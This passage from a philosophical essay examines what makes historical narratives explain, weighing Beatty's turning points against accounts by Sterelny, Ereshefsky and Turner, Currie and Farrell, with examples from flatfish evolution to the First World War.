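Beatty could retreat further to an epistemic reading, on which an alternative was open if nobody at the time could have ruled it out. This reading does not require physics to be indeterministic. At half past seven nobody in either fleet could have been sure that the deputy would not wait, so his waiting counts as open, as it should.

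The epistemic reading also counts some closed alternatives as open. Suppose that the stroke left the admiral unable to speak or write. The deputy might have hoped that somebody on the flagship knew the plan, and he could not have ruled this out. But the admiral had told nobody, so the deputy would not have learned the plan by eight o'clock even if he had questioned every man aboard. His ignorance of this did not give the fleet another way to win.

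Ignorance also varies between people. A doctor who had examined the admiral the night before might have put his chance of a stroke by morning at 90 percent, while the crew, who thought him healthy, would have said 1 percent. If openness is ignorance, the stroke was wide open to the crew and nearly closed to the doctor, and there is no further question of how open it was. As medicine improved, strokes of this kind would stop being turning points, although nothing about the battle would have changed. Ereshefsky and Turner could accept this, since they think the need for a narrative depends on what people know. Beatty would find it harder to accept, because he wanted turning points to be a feature of the history that doesn't depend on what its audience knows.

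Müller has a separate argument against the epistemic reading, from regret. Before the man left home, he did not know whether he would take the umbrella. Later he knew that he had not taken it. If that were all there was to his having been able to take it, he would merely have learned something, and learning something is no reason for regret. (Müller grants that hope may be different. He hopes that his daughter will lead a happy life, and he could hope this even if her life were already fixed, so long as he didn't know how it would go.)

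A determinist can agree that regret involves more than ignorance. The man would have taken the umbrella if he had glanced at the sky, and it was up to him to glance. These facts about what depended on what can hold even if he was never going to look up. Müller's argument therefore counts against reducing the alternatives to ignorance, but it doesn't establish that the future really branched. Müller admits that the theory of action is "notoriously difficult", and he looks for a stronger case in scientific experiments, where researchers deliberately set conditions they could have set differently. The determinist will presumably make the same reply about the researchers.

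If openness is only ignorance, what could have happened is also harder to distinguish from rival hypotheses about what did happen. Farrell's claim that the two are the same is much closer to being right if "the deputy could have waited" means only that nobody could rule it out.

The philosopher of science Daniel Swaim once accepted something close to this. In *The Roles of Possibility and Mechanism in Narrative Explanation* (2018), he argues that a narrative explanation needs a space of possibilities and a causal mechanism. The space exists because the evidence now available fits more than one sequence of events. An adequate mechanism gives researchers a reason to favour one sequence over the others, and Swaim holds that without such a mechanism there is no explanation.

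The flatfish illustrates how the two parts work together. Anatomy alone allows several routes from an upright fish to a flat one with both eyes on top. Darwin's route requires fish to inherit a shift in eye position that their parents acquired by straining, which is not how inheritance works. Beatty's route, in which head-raising came first, needs only natural selection, which could have produced the change. This is a reason to prefer Beatty's history.

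Farrell replies that scientists in every field have evidence that fits more than one hypothesis, so this can't be what distinguishes narrative explanation. She is right about Swaim's space of possibilities, which consists of rival accounts of what happened. Swaim's view has another awkward consequence. If palaeontologists found fossils that settled every stage of the flatfish's evolution, the space would shrink to a single history, yet the story of how the eye moved would explain at least as well as it does now.

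### What a flatfish could do

Swaim (2021) later proposed a different account in *What Is Narrative Possibility?*, treating possibility in a narrative as an ecological relation between the central subject and its environment. He presents this as an alternative to "metaphysical" and "epistemological" approaches and thinks it keeps some of the insights of both. In the journal version, he argues for it on the grounds that a narrative explanation has to draw on the right range of possibilities, and that his approach, unlike the other two, sets the limits of this range correctly.

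The flatfish is a good test case. The central subject is the lineage, and the alternative is that its members kept lying flat and never raised their heads. On the metaphysical reading, the range of alternatives depends on physics. If determinism is true, the range contains only what actually happened. If quantum chances affect which mutations occur, it contains this alternative but also many freak outcomes that no zoologist would mention, such as the same rare mutation in every egg of a generation. On the epistemic reading, the range contains whatever zoologists have been unable to rule out. That range has shrunk since Mivart's day, although what was possible for the ancient fish has not changed.

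On the ecological reading, which alternatives were open depends on what fish with those bodies could do in those surroundings. They could raise their heads if their fins could prop them up and there was something useful to see above the sand. They could also lie still, provided that enough prey came within reach. They could not grow a long neck, since fish have no neck to lengthen. A zoologist can investigate these possibilities by watching living flounders and measuring the strength of their fins, without taking a view on determinism. The reading also makes sense of Beatty's appeal to groupers, which are good evidence of what the ancestors of flatfish could have done if the two were alike in body and surroundings, but weak evidence if groupers stay upright because their bodies are the wrong shape for lying flat.

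Swaim's approach fares better here than its rivals, though someone must still decide how closely to describe the fish and the sea floor. The description "a bottom-dwelling fish on sand" leaves many paths open, while one that included the position of every molecule might leave only one. Beatty would have the same trouble with his coin, which is unpredictable only to people who describe the toss in the ordinary way. In both cases, the right level of description has to come from the practice of the people who study such things.

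The approach also does not suit every turning point. In the story of the battle, the central subject is the fleet. Whether the deputy could have held back the left wing depends on the fleet's signals, the wind and the distance to the enemy, which can reasonably be called "ecological" factors. But the admiral's stroke happened inside one man's head. One could count the admiral as part of the fleet's environment, or briefly make him the central subject, but either would look like a device for saving the theory. The deputy's waiting and the admiral's good health may have been possible in different ways.

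### Evidence for what did not happen

A historian who claims that an alternative was open needs evidence for it, and the historian Richard Evans doubts that much exists. In *Altered Pasts* (2013), he attacks counterfactual history. According to *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*, a review of the book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Evans thinks that historians must follow rules of evidence and that there is little or nothing to apply these rules to when the subject is what might have happened. Evans adds that long-range speculations skip too many links between the altered event and its supposed results, and that writers who imagine a politician making a different decision tend to give this one person the power to overturn massive historical forces.

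One of the writers Evans criticizes is Niall Ferguson, who speculated that if Britain had stood aside for even a few weeks in 1914, the Continent might have become somewhat like the European Union, and Britain might have kept far more of its power overseas. Evans answers that there is no evidence that Germany's war aims would have been more limited if Britain had stayed out.

Sunstein points out that Evans himself argues counterfactually when he suggests that Germany would not have scaled back its aims. Evans does so elsewhere too. He believes that Weimar democracy was essentially doomed by the early 1930s, but he allows that something other than Nazi rule could have replaced it in 1933. With more skilful manoeuvring by men like General Schleicher, the army might have ended up running the country. Beatty's account requires this sort of judgement, which gives a date and distinguishes an alternative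 that had closed from one that was still open.

Sunstein agrees with Evans about many particular counterfactuals, and he sorts the bad ones by their faults. Some conflict with what historians know about the circumstances. Others depend on a very long chain of events, as does Barbara Tuchman's suggestion that a meeting between Mao Zedong and Franklin Roosevelt in 1945 could have prevented the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Others imagine a change, such as Nazi Germany having mobile phones, that would alter so much else that nobody can say anything about the result. Sunstein thinks Evans has no satisfactory answer to counterfactuals without any of these faults.

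In *The Possibilities of History*, the philosopher Daniel Nolan concedes to Evans that long and detailed alternative histories are marginal to good historical work. Nolan thinks, for example, that there is no right answer to who would have been president of the United States in 1990 if Abraham Lincoln had not been assassinated. The years after 1865 could have continued in many ways, all equally good candidates for what would have happened, and they end with different presidents. But if John Wilkes Booth's attempt in April 1865 had failed, Lincoln would have been president that June. There was no second gunman, and Lincoln is still president that month in all of these continuations. A historian can therefore support a claim about an alternative by limiting it to the near future and keeping it general enough to be true in every plausible continuation.

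Nolan is mainly interested in feasible alternatives, and he thinks feasibility comes in degrees. He assumes, as people seem to do whenever they make a decision, that things could often feasibly go more than one way, and he doesn't try to refute determinism. When Rudolf Hess flew to Britain in 1941 to propose an arrangement against the Soviet Union, he had almost no chance of success. A similar Anglo-German pact in 1936 also seems remote to Nolan, but perhaps less so, and he can imagine historians disagreeing about it based on how much sympathy the British elite had for such a pact. Feasible alternatives are also useful for comparison. To explain why a world war broke out in 1914 and not during the Agadir crisis of 1911, a historian should ask how a world war could have started in 1911 and what was missing.

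Evans and Nolan disagree most directly about the order in which historians reason. Evans accepts that if one event caused another, some counterfactual usually follows. But he thinks historians establish the cause first and infer the counterfactual from it, so the counterfactual doesn't help them identify the cause. Nolan replies that historians put forward and challenge both kinds of claim together until they reach some agreement. He admits that each side can cite historians whose descriptions of their own practice support it. He adds that if people never used counterfactuals to reach conclusions about causes, it would be hard to see why they have them at all. This is not very persuasive, because he has just listed other uses for them, such as making decisions and assigning blame. He is more persuasive when he says that only a close study of how historians actually reason about causes might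 settle the matter.

Evans supports his conclusion with a remark he credits to the sociologist Max Weber, that judgements of possibility are, and must be, hidden in every line of every historical book. Nolan checked the source and found only one similar sentence, in which Weber says that such judgements must be present if the work is to have "value for knowledge" but doesn't mention hiding them.

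Evans makes an exception for the economist Robert Fogel, who built a statistical model of the American economy without railways and found that their effect had been modest. Evans thinks Fogel was not really asking a "what-if" question, since he proposed no real alternative to what happened. This is a fair description by Beatty's standard. Fogel's result concerns how far the economy was contingent upon the railways, and it would be just as informative if the railways had been inevitable. To show that they might not have come, a historian would need other evidence, such as a vote in Congress that nearly went the other way, or papers in which the decision-makers set out the alternatives they were considering.

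## Outcomes that were likely all along

Beatty writes in his 2016 article that "we need a narrative when we don't otherwise know what will happen next". If he is right, a narrative seems unnecessary when the outcome was probable from the start. Ereshefsky and Turner object that historians also explain highly predictable outcomes, and that the need for a narrative shouldn't depend on the outcome being improbable.

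Beatty has a partial reply, since his sentence is about the next event and not about the ending. People can know roughly how a story will end and have no idea how it will get there. But a probable outcome leaves little room for turning points on the way to it. Suppose that on the branching tree C₁ has a probability of 0.95 as seen from A, and the first fork is an even chance. Then

0.95 = 0.5 × *a* + 0.5 × *b*.

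Neither *a* nor *b* can be more than 1, so neither can be less than 0.9. Whichever branch history takes, the chance of C₁ changes very little. A fork can matter more if one of its branches was unlikely. If *p* is 0.95, for example, C₁ could be certain after B₁ and impossible after B₂. So a probable outcome can still have turning points, but the alternatives that would have prevented it must have been improbable.

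### How much detail an explanation needs

*In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit 1992) opposes the assumption that more detail always makes an explanation better, which would give historians a reason to tell the whole story even when the outcome was likely all along. As an example of this assumption, it quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who wrote that "a more detailed explanation is also an end in itself". According to Ereshefsky and Turner, the paper introduced the distinction between robust-process and actual-sequence explanation, which the philosopher Kim Sterelny later took up.

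An actual-sequence explanation traces the particular events that led to an outcome. A robust-process explanation shows that the outcome would have come about even if many of the details had been different. Sterelny and Griffiths illustrate both with the First World War in *Sex and Death*, their 1999 introduction to the philosophy of biology. An explanation based on Europe's political divisions is meant to show that some such war was very probable. A detailed account of the diplomatic and military manoeuvres shows how Europe got the war it actually had. Sterelny and Griffiths think the two kinds of explanation are compatible, but that adding detail improves an actual-sequence explanation and makes a robust-process explanation worse. For instance, a robust-process explanation should leave out Sir Edward Grey, because he is not the British foreign secretary in some of the histories that lead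 to a similar war.

They needed the distinction for natural selection. One of their examples is the tabby coat of feral cats in Australia, which they suppose spread because of predation on kittens. A biologist who recorded the death of every kitten would know far more about the history of these cats. But the record would explain the coats poorly, because the hypothesis is that tabbies would have taken over even if different kittens had died in different places.

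### Whether the war needed Sarajevo

Sterelny's *Contingency and History* (2016) compares several episodes of human history to find out why some courses of events are robust and others fragile, without claiming that history as a whole is or isn't contingent. According to Farrell, Sterelny argues that the First World War was robust because so many conditions for it were in place by 1914. Europe was unstable, its powers were in conflict and expected more conflict, and such situations reliably lead to wars. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand triggered the war, but another incident would have served nearly as well as a trigger.

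The claim that the war would have come without the assassination is stronger than the claim that a different trigger would have done as well. It also requires that another trigger was on its way and that the great powers would have failed to contain it. According to Cambridge University Press's blog exchange *Beginning the Great War* (2014), the powers settled crises peacefully in 1905, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13, although they came close to war in 1912.

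Four peaceful settlements are hard to reconcile with the idea that any serious crisis would have led to war. If each crisis had carried an independent 90 percent chance of war, the chance of getting through all four peacefully would have been 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. A moderate risk fits much better, since at 20 percent per crisis the powers would have had about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) of getting through four, though only about an 11 percent chance of getting through ten. On these invented figures, a general war was likely sooner or later, even though no single crisis was likely to start it. The real risk was probably not constant. According to the same exchange, military, technological, economic and political developments made the next crisis harder to settle. Sterelny's view is more plausible if those developments were going to last than if a few quiet years could have reversed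 them.

Sterelny's references include Richard Ned Lebow's *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!: A World without World War I*, so he knew that others had imagined the war not happening if the archduke had survived. Even if the war did not depend on the assassination, it may have depended on something else. *Applying Alex Broadbent's reverse counterfactual* (2025), a philosophical analysis of the war's causes, identifies Russia's mobilization as the pivotal cause of Germany's declaration of war. Sterelny and Griffiths can accept this, because they define a robust outcome as one that is insensitive to *some* feature of its actual history. But anyone who calls the war robust should then say what could have been different without preventing it.

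### One admiral and ten thousand couples

The lost fleet example elaborates one of Sterelny's. He remarks that an analysis of the military factors before such a battle would probably miss the causes of the defeat. To explain it, a historian has to give the actual sequence of events. One of his examples of an outcome that was likely all along is the fall in family size in Europe, which no particular couple caused or could have stopped.

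Some outcomes are likely all along partly because they average many separate decisions. Suppose 10,000 couples each decide independently whether to stop at two children, with an even chance either way. About 95 percent of the time, the proportion who stop will be between 49 and 51 percent. One couple may stop because of a quarrel and another may have a third child because of an inheritance, but such accidents largely cancel out. If an admiral has an even chance of ordering an attack, no other decisions offset his, and the whole fleet either attacks or doesn't.

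Sterelny calls the institutions that give one person this kind of influence "command-and-control" institutions. They make thousands of people act on a single decision, so one person's odd judgement or poor health can change a large event. He also thinks these institutions have not always existed, which implies that large events did not always depend so much on individuals.

Real couples copy their neighbours rather than deciding independently, and copying can make a large population unpredictable, much as early draws from Desjardins's urn influence later ones. This is presumably why Sterelny does not rely on numbers alone. According to Ereshefsky and Turner, he holds that institutions and culture also divide up a population and bias the decisions people make within it. Fairly stable institutions keep pushing most people in the same direction, so the outcome is robust for as long as those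 institutions last.

Sterelny's theory fits family size better than it fits the First World War. The armies of 1914 were enormous command structures that someone had to order to mobilize, so by his own reasoning the character of a tsar or a kaiser should have mattered a good deal. He could reply that the alliances and war plans would have left any ruler with much the same choices. But then the claim that the war was robust depends on how narrow those choices were, and establishing that takes a close study of the July crisis.

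### A story or a model

Ereshefsky and Turner rely on another of Sterelny's cases, the "secular cycles" of Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history. Turchin argues that empires go through repeated periods of chronic instability. In outline, the population grows in peaceful times until land and work run short, while the elite outgrows the positions available to it and the state runs out of money. Civil wars follow, and order returns only when the pressure has eased. The process is complicated and has several stages, but the resulting instability is predictable. Ereshefsky and Turner conclude that historical narratives can explain highly probable events, and that some narrative explanations do not describe a contingent series of events.

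Turchin's cycle is probably not a narrative explanation. Its stages come in order of time, but so do those in the account of how petrol moves a car, and the cycle is supposed to apply to both Rome and medieval France. A historian could make it look like a story by adding Rome's emperors and civil wars. But if the cycle is what explains Rome's instability, then by Sterelny and Griffiths's standard the emperors' names, like Grey's, obscure the explanation. The example shows that a predictable outcome can have an explanation with several stages, but not that the explanation needs to be a story.

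Currie and Sterelny (2017) make a better case for stories of likely outcomes. In *In defence of story-telling*, they take a narrative to be a possible explanation of a particular course of events that is interesting in its own right. Historians are interested in the exact course of events that led to the First World War, whereas chemists who study how iron rusts are not usually interested in exactly how one abandoned car rusted into the soil. Currie and Sterelny explicitly disagree with Beatty, saying that a historian could tell the story of the war precisely to show that it was inevitable, as "a perfect storm hitting the European political system". The story would still have to capture, at some level of detail, what was specific to this war.

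Beatty can accept much of this, because likelihood changes with time. A war that was nearly bound to come by 1914 may have been avoidable in 1890, and a historian who starts in 1890 can tell how it became so likely. The story would have turning points, but they would come early. Similarly, the ability of Lenski's bacteria to use citrate became likely only partway through their history.

That reply doesn't cover outcomes that were likely at every point in the story. Currie and Sterelny describe a possible example, though they use it for another purpose. In *A Cooperative Species* (2011), Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis explain the evolution of human cooperation with a series of mathematical models. Each model deals with one ingredient, such as helping or punishment, and typically shows that it could have evolved without very particular starting values. The explanation is therefore robust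 in Sterelny's sense. It has no narrative. No single model contains all the ingredients, because such a model would be too complicated to work with.

It is hard to see how people began punishing freeloaders, since punishers are at a serious disadvantage when few others join in. Bowles and Gintis suppose that people punished only where enough others nearby were willing to do so too. This requires people to signal their willingness, understand one another's signals and coordinate. Currie and Sterelny think these abilities would have evolved only among people who already cooperated a great deal. But if cooperation could not start until people punished freeloaders, punishment had to come first. The model may therefore be sound in itself but not apply to the point in history it is needed to explain.

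Currie and Sterelny found this problem by putting the stages in order, and it would exist even if every stage had been inevitable. This is the best reason to think narrative is useful where nothing depended on chance. But it is a reason to use narratives to check models, and a model that included both punishment and signalling could in principle reveal the same conflict. So it doesn't yet show that the narrative explains something no model could.

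### The cat, the bump and the earthquake

Farrell has a different objection to Sterelny. She thinks his examples of robust processes are really cases of causal overdetermination, in which several causes are present and fewer would have been enough. Such causes need not belong to one process. In her counterexample, a cat begins to push a vase off a kitchen table just as Farrell's partner bumps into the table and an earthquake shakes it. The vase would have fallen even if one of these things had not happened, but no robust process explains why it fell. Three unrelated histories happened to coincide, and an explanation has to mention them.

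Sterelny could answer that the fall was robust only in a limited way. The vase would still have fallen without the cat, but not on a slightly different morning when the cat was asleep, the partner was out and the earthquake came an hour later. That is fair, but it means that an outcome may be almost certain by the time it happens and still need an actual-sequence explanation. The vase therefore supports Ereshefsky and Turner's conclusion better than Turchin's empires do. It is also a problem for Beatty. Removing any one of the three causes would not save the vase, so none of them is a turning point on its own, though the fall plainly depended on the three together. Whether the First World War resembles the vase depends on how closely its causes were related. Farrell thinks they were similar enough to make the war an instance of a generalization, whereas the phrase "perfect storm" suggests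 causes that merely coincided.

The objection shows only that the same event can be likely under a broad description and contingent under a narrow one. Sterelny and Griffiths suggest that rhinoceroses may have been very likely to evolve horns, perhaps for defence, but that the African rhinoceros may have two horns, rather than one like its Indian relative, only because of particular events in its ancestry. Inkpen and Turner (2012), in *The Topography of Historical Contingency*, likewise hold that how contingent an event is depends on the scale at which one considers it. To explain why the great powers fought a general war in the early twentieth century, a historian may need to discuss alliances and armaments but say very little about Sarajevo. Explaining why they went to war in the summer of 1914 requires an account of the assassination and the weeks that followed it.

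## Whether contingency is enough to make a story explain

Ereshefsky and Turner's objection about likely outcomes is that a story can explain without much contingency. They also argue that contingency is not enough to make a story explain. They give two examples that meet both of Beatty's conditions, since in each the outcome was contingent upon an event that was itself contingent per se. One is a standard covering-law case, and the other is a story that explains very little.

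### Copper in acid

Suppose someone drops a piece of copper into hot, concentrated sulphuric acid, and it dissolves. Hempel would explain this by an initial condition, that the copper was in the acid, and a law about what such acid does to copper. The copper would not have dissolved if nobody had dropped it in, and nobody had to drop it in. So this explanation meets Beatty's conditions, which were supposed to bring out what is special about narrative explanation, even though it is the kind that philosophers usually contrast with narrative.

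Beatty and Desjardins count dependence on an initial condition as a form of historicity. Ereshefsky and Turner object because they think a historical explanation has to follow a path, which requires at least one event between the initial condition and the outcome. They cite the historian of science Alistair Crombie, who described historical reasoning in science as tracing things to a common source and then looking for the causes that made them diverge.

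A defender of Beatty could reply that the law explains only what happened once the copper was in the acid. If the copper was a Roman coin in a museum, chemistry doesn't explain how it got there. The explanation might be that a new assistant mistook the acid for water because somebody had moved the labels. Beatty and Carrera also hold that the more forks there were on the way to an outcome, the more history matters to it. The copper has one fork, so it would rank at the bottom of their scale.

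Anyone who accepts this reply gives up a sharp distinction between narrative and covering-law explanations, but can largely keep Beatty's more modest claim that stories are especially good at explaining contingent outcomes.

### Ada, Benson and Cecilia

The other example is a short story. Ada runs for a train, catches it and happens to stand next to Benson. Her shopping bag reminds him that he needs groceries, so he gets off at the next stop and finds a shop, where he puts apples in his basket. Cecilia, who is there to buy fruit, sees him do it and buys apples too.

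Ereshefsky and Turner find this a poor explanation of why Cecilia bought apples, though they admit it might work in some context. Ada might have missed the train and Benson might have stayed on it, and either would have changed the chances of what followed. The story therefore meets Beatty's standard and Desjardins's three conditions. Ereshefsky and Turner think it has neither a direction of development nor anything that persists from beginning to end.

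Another diagnosis is that the story starts too early. Beatty lets the puzzle decide how far back to go, as he does with flatfish, and for Cecilia's apples it is enough to go back to Benson's basket. Some invented figures show how little Ada contributes. Suppose that her catching the train raises the chance of Benson's going to the shop from 0.1 to 0.5. If he goes, there is a 0.2 chance that he takes apples while Cecilia is looking, and the sight of this raises the chance that she buys some from 0.4 to 0.6. Ada's run then changes the probability of Cecilia's purchase by

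(0.5 − 0.1) × 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.016,

or less than two percentage points. The admiral's stroke made a far larger difference to the battle.

This also fits Woodward's observation in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* that people tend to regard very sensitive causal claims as defective or at least non-standard. A causal claim is sensitive if it would easily have been false in slightly different circumstances. "Cecilia bought apples because Ada caught her train" is a very sensitive claim.

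We can test the two diagnoses against each other by strengthening the story's links. Suppose that Benson never shops unless something reminds him, that he always buys apples, and that Cecilia copies whatever he does. The story still has no persisting subject and no direction, but now it explains quite well, in a roundabout way, why Cecilia buys apples. So the original seems to fail mainly because its links are weak. But if "contingent upon" is a yes-or-no matter, the original story passes, so Beatty's defender must concede that he needs a graded version like Desjardins's.

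### A subject and a direction

Ereshefsky and Turner build their account from the work of earlier philosophers of history. They take the idea of a central subject from a 1975 article by David Hull, who credited it to the philosopher Morton White. Hull called the central subject "the main strand around which the historical narrative is woven". A central subject has to exist at particular times and places, so a person, a society, a species or a lineage of traits can be one, but empires in general cannot.

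In the story of the Hawaiian Islands, the subject is the archipelago. Kauai, at the western end of the main islands, formed about five million years ago, and Oahu about three million years ago. The island of Hawaii is about 400,000 years old and is still growing. A subject may also stay the same. Swallows have changed very little in how they build their nests, and a narrative can trace the forces that prevented change.

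The idea of a direction comes from Gallie, who said that following a story takes "some vague appreciation of its drift or direction". Ereshefsky and Turner make this a little more definite. In their account, the narrative puts causally connected events in the order that produced the outcome, and its audience senses that it is getting closer to that outcome, although the direction is usually clear only in hindsight.

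Gallie also wrote of "thickening" a narrative, which means filling its gaps with further steps, and "tightening" it, which means bringing out how later steps depended on earlier ones. Ereshefsky and Turner, unlike Beatty, use these ideas to grade historical explanations. A thicker narrative is stronger, as long as the added steps are causally relevant to the outcome. An explanation that cites only an initial condition is very thin.

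They illustrate this with insect wings. Most flying insects have two pairs, whereas birds have one. According to the biologist Sean Carroll, insect wings evolved from the gills of ancient aquatic crustaceans. The thinnest version of the story gives only this origin. The crustaceans had gills on many segments, which provided the material for more than one pair of wings. Bat wings, by contrast, evolved from a mammal's single pair of forelimbs.

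That leaves open why insects have two pairs and not three or ten. To thicken the story, Ereshefsky and Turner add changes in the Hox genes, which influence what grows on each segment:

1. At first, all the segments of the trunk had appendages.
2. Hox 5 appeared, and primitive insects no longer had appendages at the tail end.
3. Hox 9 and Hox 10 appeared, and the abdomen lost its appendages.
4. Hox 8 appeared, which left wings only on the thorax, the middle part of the body.

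The appendages also changed function. They began as gills in young insects that lived in water. Later insects had gills as larvae and wings as adults, and later still, insects with no aquatic stage had only wings. With each transition, the insects moved from water towards air and so faced different selection pressures. Every added step fills a gap in the story, and because the number of wings depended on these steps, adding them also connects the events in the story more closely.

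Half of Beatty's account is the requirement of causal relevance, which means that the outcome was contingent upon each step. Ereshefsky and Turner drop the other half, so on their view the story of the wings would be just as strong if the Hox genes had been bound to change in this order.

It is less clear that the subject and the direction explain anything. If Cecilia's diary records that she woke up, fed the cat and bought apples, it has a persisting subject, but it explains the apples no better than Ada's train does. It is also unclear what getting closer to the outcome means. If it means that the outcome becomes more probable, the apple story has a direction too, because each step makes Cecilia's purchase a little more likely. A central subject is more useful for deciding what belongs in a story. Countless causes led to the wings of insects, and a biologist can use the lineage of appendages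 to choose among them.

In *Non-causal Connections in Scientific Narratives*, Álvarez Arias (2026) separates continuity further from causation. He uses a case from the study of sediments to argue that relations of kinship can connect the parts of a narrative without explaining anything causally. If he is right, continuity matters to how scientists identify a changing phenomenon, which is different from explaining it.

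Farrell objects that a coherent story of this kind is only a hypothesis that deserves consideration, because scientists require every hypothesis to be coherent. This is true, but it concerns whether to believe the story, and Ereshefsky and Turner are asking what makes a story explanatory if it is true. Her other objection is harder to answer. Ereshefsky and Turner say that thickening brings the path "into sharper focus", and she replies that they only describe higher resolution and don't explain why it is better.

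### Giant mongooses and giant dinosaurs

In the 2014 article *Narratives, mechanisms and progress in historical science*, Adrian Currie, who defended storytelling with Sterelny, tries to say when a historical explanation needs many steps. He distinguishes simple narratives from complex ones. A simple narrative contains little causal detail and is "embedded" in a regularity, meaning that it treats its case as an instance of a general pattern. A complex narrative has more detail and is not embedded in a regularity.

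Currie (2015), in *Against Simple Stories*, illustrates the difference with two kinds of large animal. The fossa of Madagascar is a relative of the mongoose that grows nearly a metre long, not counting its tail, climbs trees and eats lemurs. Its weasel-sized ancestors reached the island about 20 million years ago, when nothing there was eating the lemurs. Animals on islands often evolve strange sizes and shapes because they face less competition and find ways of life that no other animal has taken up. Explaining the fossa to someone who knows this pattern takes little more than saying that its ancestors arrived.

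The sauropods, long-necked dinosaurs such as *Diplodocus*, have no such explanation. The longest reached about 30 metres, against 12 for the largest land mammal. Currie needs several separate facts to explain this:

- A long neck let a sauropod gather food over a wide area without moving its body, much as a long hose saves dragging a heavy vacuum cleaner around a room.
- Sauropods didn't chew, so they could eat fast and didn't need a big head full of teeth, which would have made a long neck a burden.
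- They laid many eggs. Very large animals tend to have small populations, which a bad season can wipe out, but the eggs allowed sauropod numbers to recover.
- Predators such as *Allosaurus* were becoming more formidable, and an animal could escape them by growing too big to eat.

The first three made great size possible, and the predators made it advantageous. Mammals lacked this combination, so no general rule about land animals applies to this case.

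Farrell objects that ordinary covering-law explanations count as simple narratives on Currie's scheme, just as the copper met Beatty's conditions. Currie can probably accept this, because he sees explanatory forms as complementary strategies and declines to separate them by a strict definition. Farrell also objects that he doesn't say how to measure detail, or why narratives should have more of it than other explanations.

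Currie (2019), in *Simplicity, one-shot hypotheses and paleobiological explanation*, had already offered a measure. Detail is the number of difference-makers that a narrative cites, in Woodward's sense of factors whose alteration would alter the outcome. His example begins with a simple model of how a population changes:

Δ*N* = *B* − *D* + *I* − *E*,

where *B* is births, *D* deaths, *I* immigration and *E* emigration. Suppose that a species has just reached a remote island, where 60 are born in a year, 20 die and none come or go. The population grows by 40, and the model explains why. If a predator then arrives and the numbers begin to rise and fall in a regular cycle, one needs a different model, which includes the predator. To explain the whole history, one has to say when and why the first model stopped being adequate. The narrative is more complex because it cites more difference-makers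 and because neither model, as applied, covers the whole sequence.

The measure answers half of Farrell's complaint. It doesn't explain why some outcomes need so many difference-makers in the first place.

### Peculiar targets

Currie's explanation, in *Scientific Knowledge & the Deep Past* (2019), is that some things are more "peculiar" than others. A thing's "modal profile" describes how it might change, and how likely it is to change, under various conditions. The more sensitive this profile is to the processes that produced the thing or keep it going, the more peculiar the thing is in Currie's sense.

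Currie illustrates peculiarity with a factory that makes widgets. If customers care only about reliability, how the factory colours its widgets makes no difference to their future. If customers are collectors who like variety, changing the colouring process affects how well the widgets sell, and so whether the factory keeps making them. The widgets are peculiar with respect to the colouring process only in the second market. Currie thinks that peculiar things tend to have complicated, distinctive histories spread out over time, and that narratives are well suited to such histories.

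Farrell replies that everything depends on the processes that produce and maintain it, so nothing can be more peculiar than anything else. This seems wrong, because Currie measures peculiarity by how much a thing's modal profile would change if those processes had been different, and that change can be close to zero. A piece of copper dissolves in the same way whether it came from a mine or an old pipe, whereas what a lineage of dinosaurs could evolve into depended heavily on the anatomy and habits it had inherited. By this standard the sauropods are peculiar and the copper is not, as Ereshefsky and Turner wanted.

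Currie's notion of peculiarity is still somewhat vague. He thinks peculiarity can be found nearly everywhere if one looks hard enough, and that it depends on how one describes a thing and which processes one considers. He gives no rule for choosing the processes, so two historians who choose different ones could rank the same events differently by peculiarity.

His account overlaps with Beatty's, since both hold that a narrative places what happened among other possibilities. But he gives three reasons for not building the account on turning points:

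- A history with no dramatic forks may be dull but true, and a historian who expects forks may find more of them than there were.
- Historians also want to know why things stayed the same. The partnership between flowering plants and the insects that pollinate them, which arose in the Cretaceous, has lasted about a hundred million years, and the explanation may be that there was never much chance of its ending.
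- Some changes are gradual. If *Triceratops* evolved by slow steps, there may have been no moment that decided the matter.

Beatty can answer the point about gradual change, since a slow trend can consist of many small forks, like the draws from Desjardins's urn, even if nobody could narrate them one by one. The point about stability is harder for him to answer. He could include the occasions on which the partnership might have ended, but in some cases there may have been none. An explanation of why no alternative was open is close to a robust-process explanation, and as with the earlier cases of likely outcomes, the question is whether it has to be a story.

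### When the link from beginning to end is unstable

Farrell asks when a causal explanation would look like a story. She answers that it does when it explains a particular event whose link to the "first relevant cause" is unstable. She has not published the paper in a journal, but she presented the same account in *Causal Properties of Narrative Explanations*, a talk at the University of Pittsburgh (Farrell 2026).

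She takes her notion of causation from Woodward. On his minimal criterion, *X* causes *Y* if there are some background circumstances in which changing *X*, and nothing else, would change *Y* or its probability. This is easy to satisfy, because one set of circumstances is enough. In *Causation in Biology*, Woodward (2009) defines stability in terms of whether the relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. It comes in degrees. *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* borrows an example of a stable link from David Lewis. A man shot through the heart at close range will very probably die, whatever the weather, his income or his previous state of health.

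Farrell's main example is a theory of human evolution from the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy's book *Mothers and Others*. Hrdy wants to explain why people became so cooperative and so good at language and at understanding one another's minds, when their nearest relatives did not. Her story begins with the last common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos. That ancestor could probably imitate others, at least in infancy, and had some grasp of what others were thinking.

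Let *b* stand for the ancestor's mental capacities and *e* for those of modern humans. The link between them is causal, since a different ancestor would have had different descendants. But *b* explains very little by itself, because the same ancestor also gave rise to chimpanzees and bonobos. In Farrell's terms, *P*(*e* | *b*), the probability of human capacities given that ancestor, hardly differs from *P*(*e*), their probability without that information.

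So Hrdy adds events in between. Some change in the environment favoured cooperative breeding, in which others help mothers raise their young. With more help, children could take longer to grow up. Natural selection already favoured larger brains, and now there was enough time and energy to grow them. Selection could then shape these larger brains into the kind of mind people have.

Each addition to the story states a condition that the explanation had taken for granted. The link from ancestor to human held only where cooperative breeding happened to arise, and the explanation didn't indicate this until Hrdy mentioned it. With invented figures, the chance of human capacities evolving might be 1 percent given the ancestor alone, 10 percent once cooperative breeding is added, and 30 percent once long childhoods and larger brains are added too. Biologists generally accept that cooperative breeding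 was important, but some think other factors mattered as much or more.

This gives Farrell a reason to prefer thicker narratives that doesn't depend on a metaphor. Added events make the actual outcome more probable. It also gives her three tests of a narrative explanation:

1. how much the events in the story raise the probability of the outcome;
2. how good the evidence is that these events happened;
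3. how good the evidence is that each caused the next.

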